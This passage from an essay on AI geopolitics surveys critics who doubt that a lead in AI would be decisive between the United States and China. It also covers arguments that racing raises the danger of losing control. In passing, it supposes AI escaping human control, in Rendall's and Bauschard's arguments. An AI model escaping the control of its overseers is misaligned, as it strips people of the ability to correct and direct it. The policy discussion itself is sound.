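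Other critics expect AI to become very powerful but doubt that a lead would be decisive. A commentator for Australia's Lowy Institute writes, "I am not a skeptic of AI", but doubts only that the first country to reach superintelligence could keep a monopoly on it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will copy each advance. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, rejects the idea of a single race in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) because the United States and China are following different paths. James Fearon argues in a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Better models alone don't refute these critics, but they would have to change their minds if one country's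 lead kept growing despite copying, or if its AI could reliably find the other's submarines.

Rendall and his co-authors, like Tegmark, object to the strategy itself. They argue that the more decisive AI might be, the harder a rival will try to stop the leader, and the more a hasty leader could lose by failing to control what it builds. Bauschard argues that Amodei is inconsistent about this risk of losing control, because he warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety but treats it as an obedient weapon of the state when he writes about China.

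The two camps should therefore respond in opposite ways to evidence that AI is becoming decisive. If a method of tracking every submarine were proven, Posen would have a reason to reconsider and would move closer to Amodei, while Rendall would have another reason to want the race stopped.
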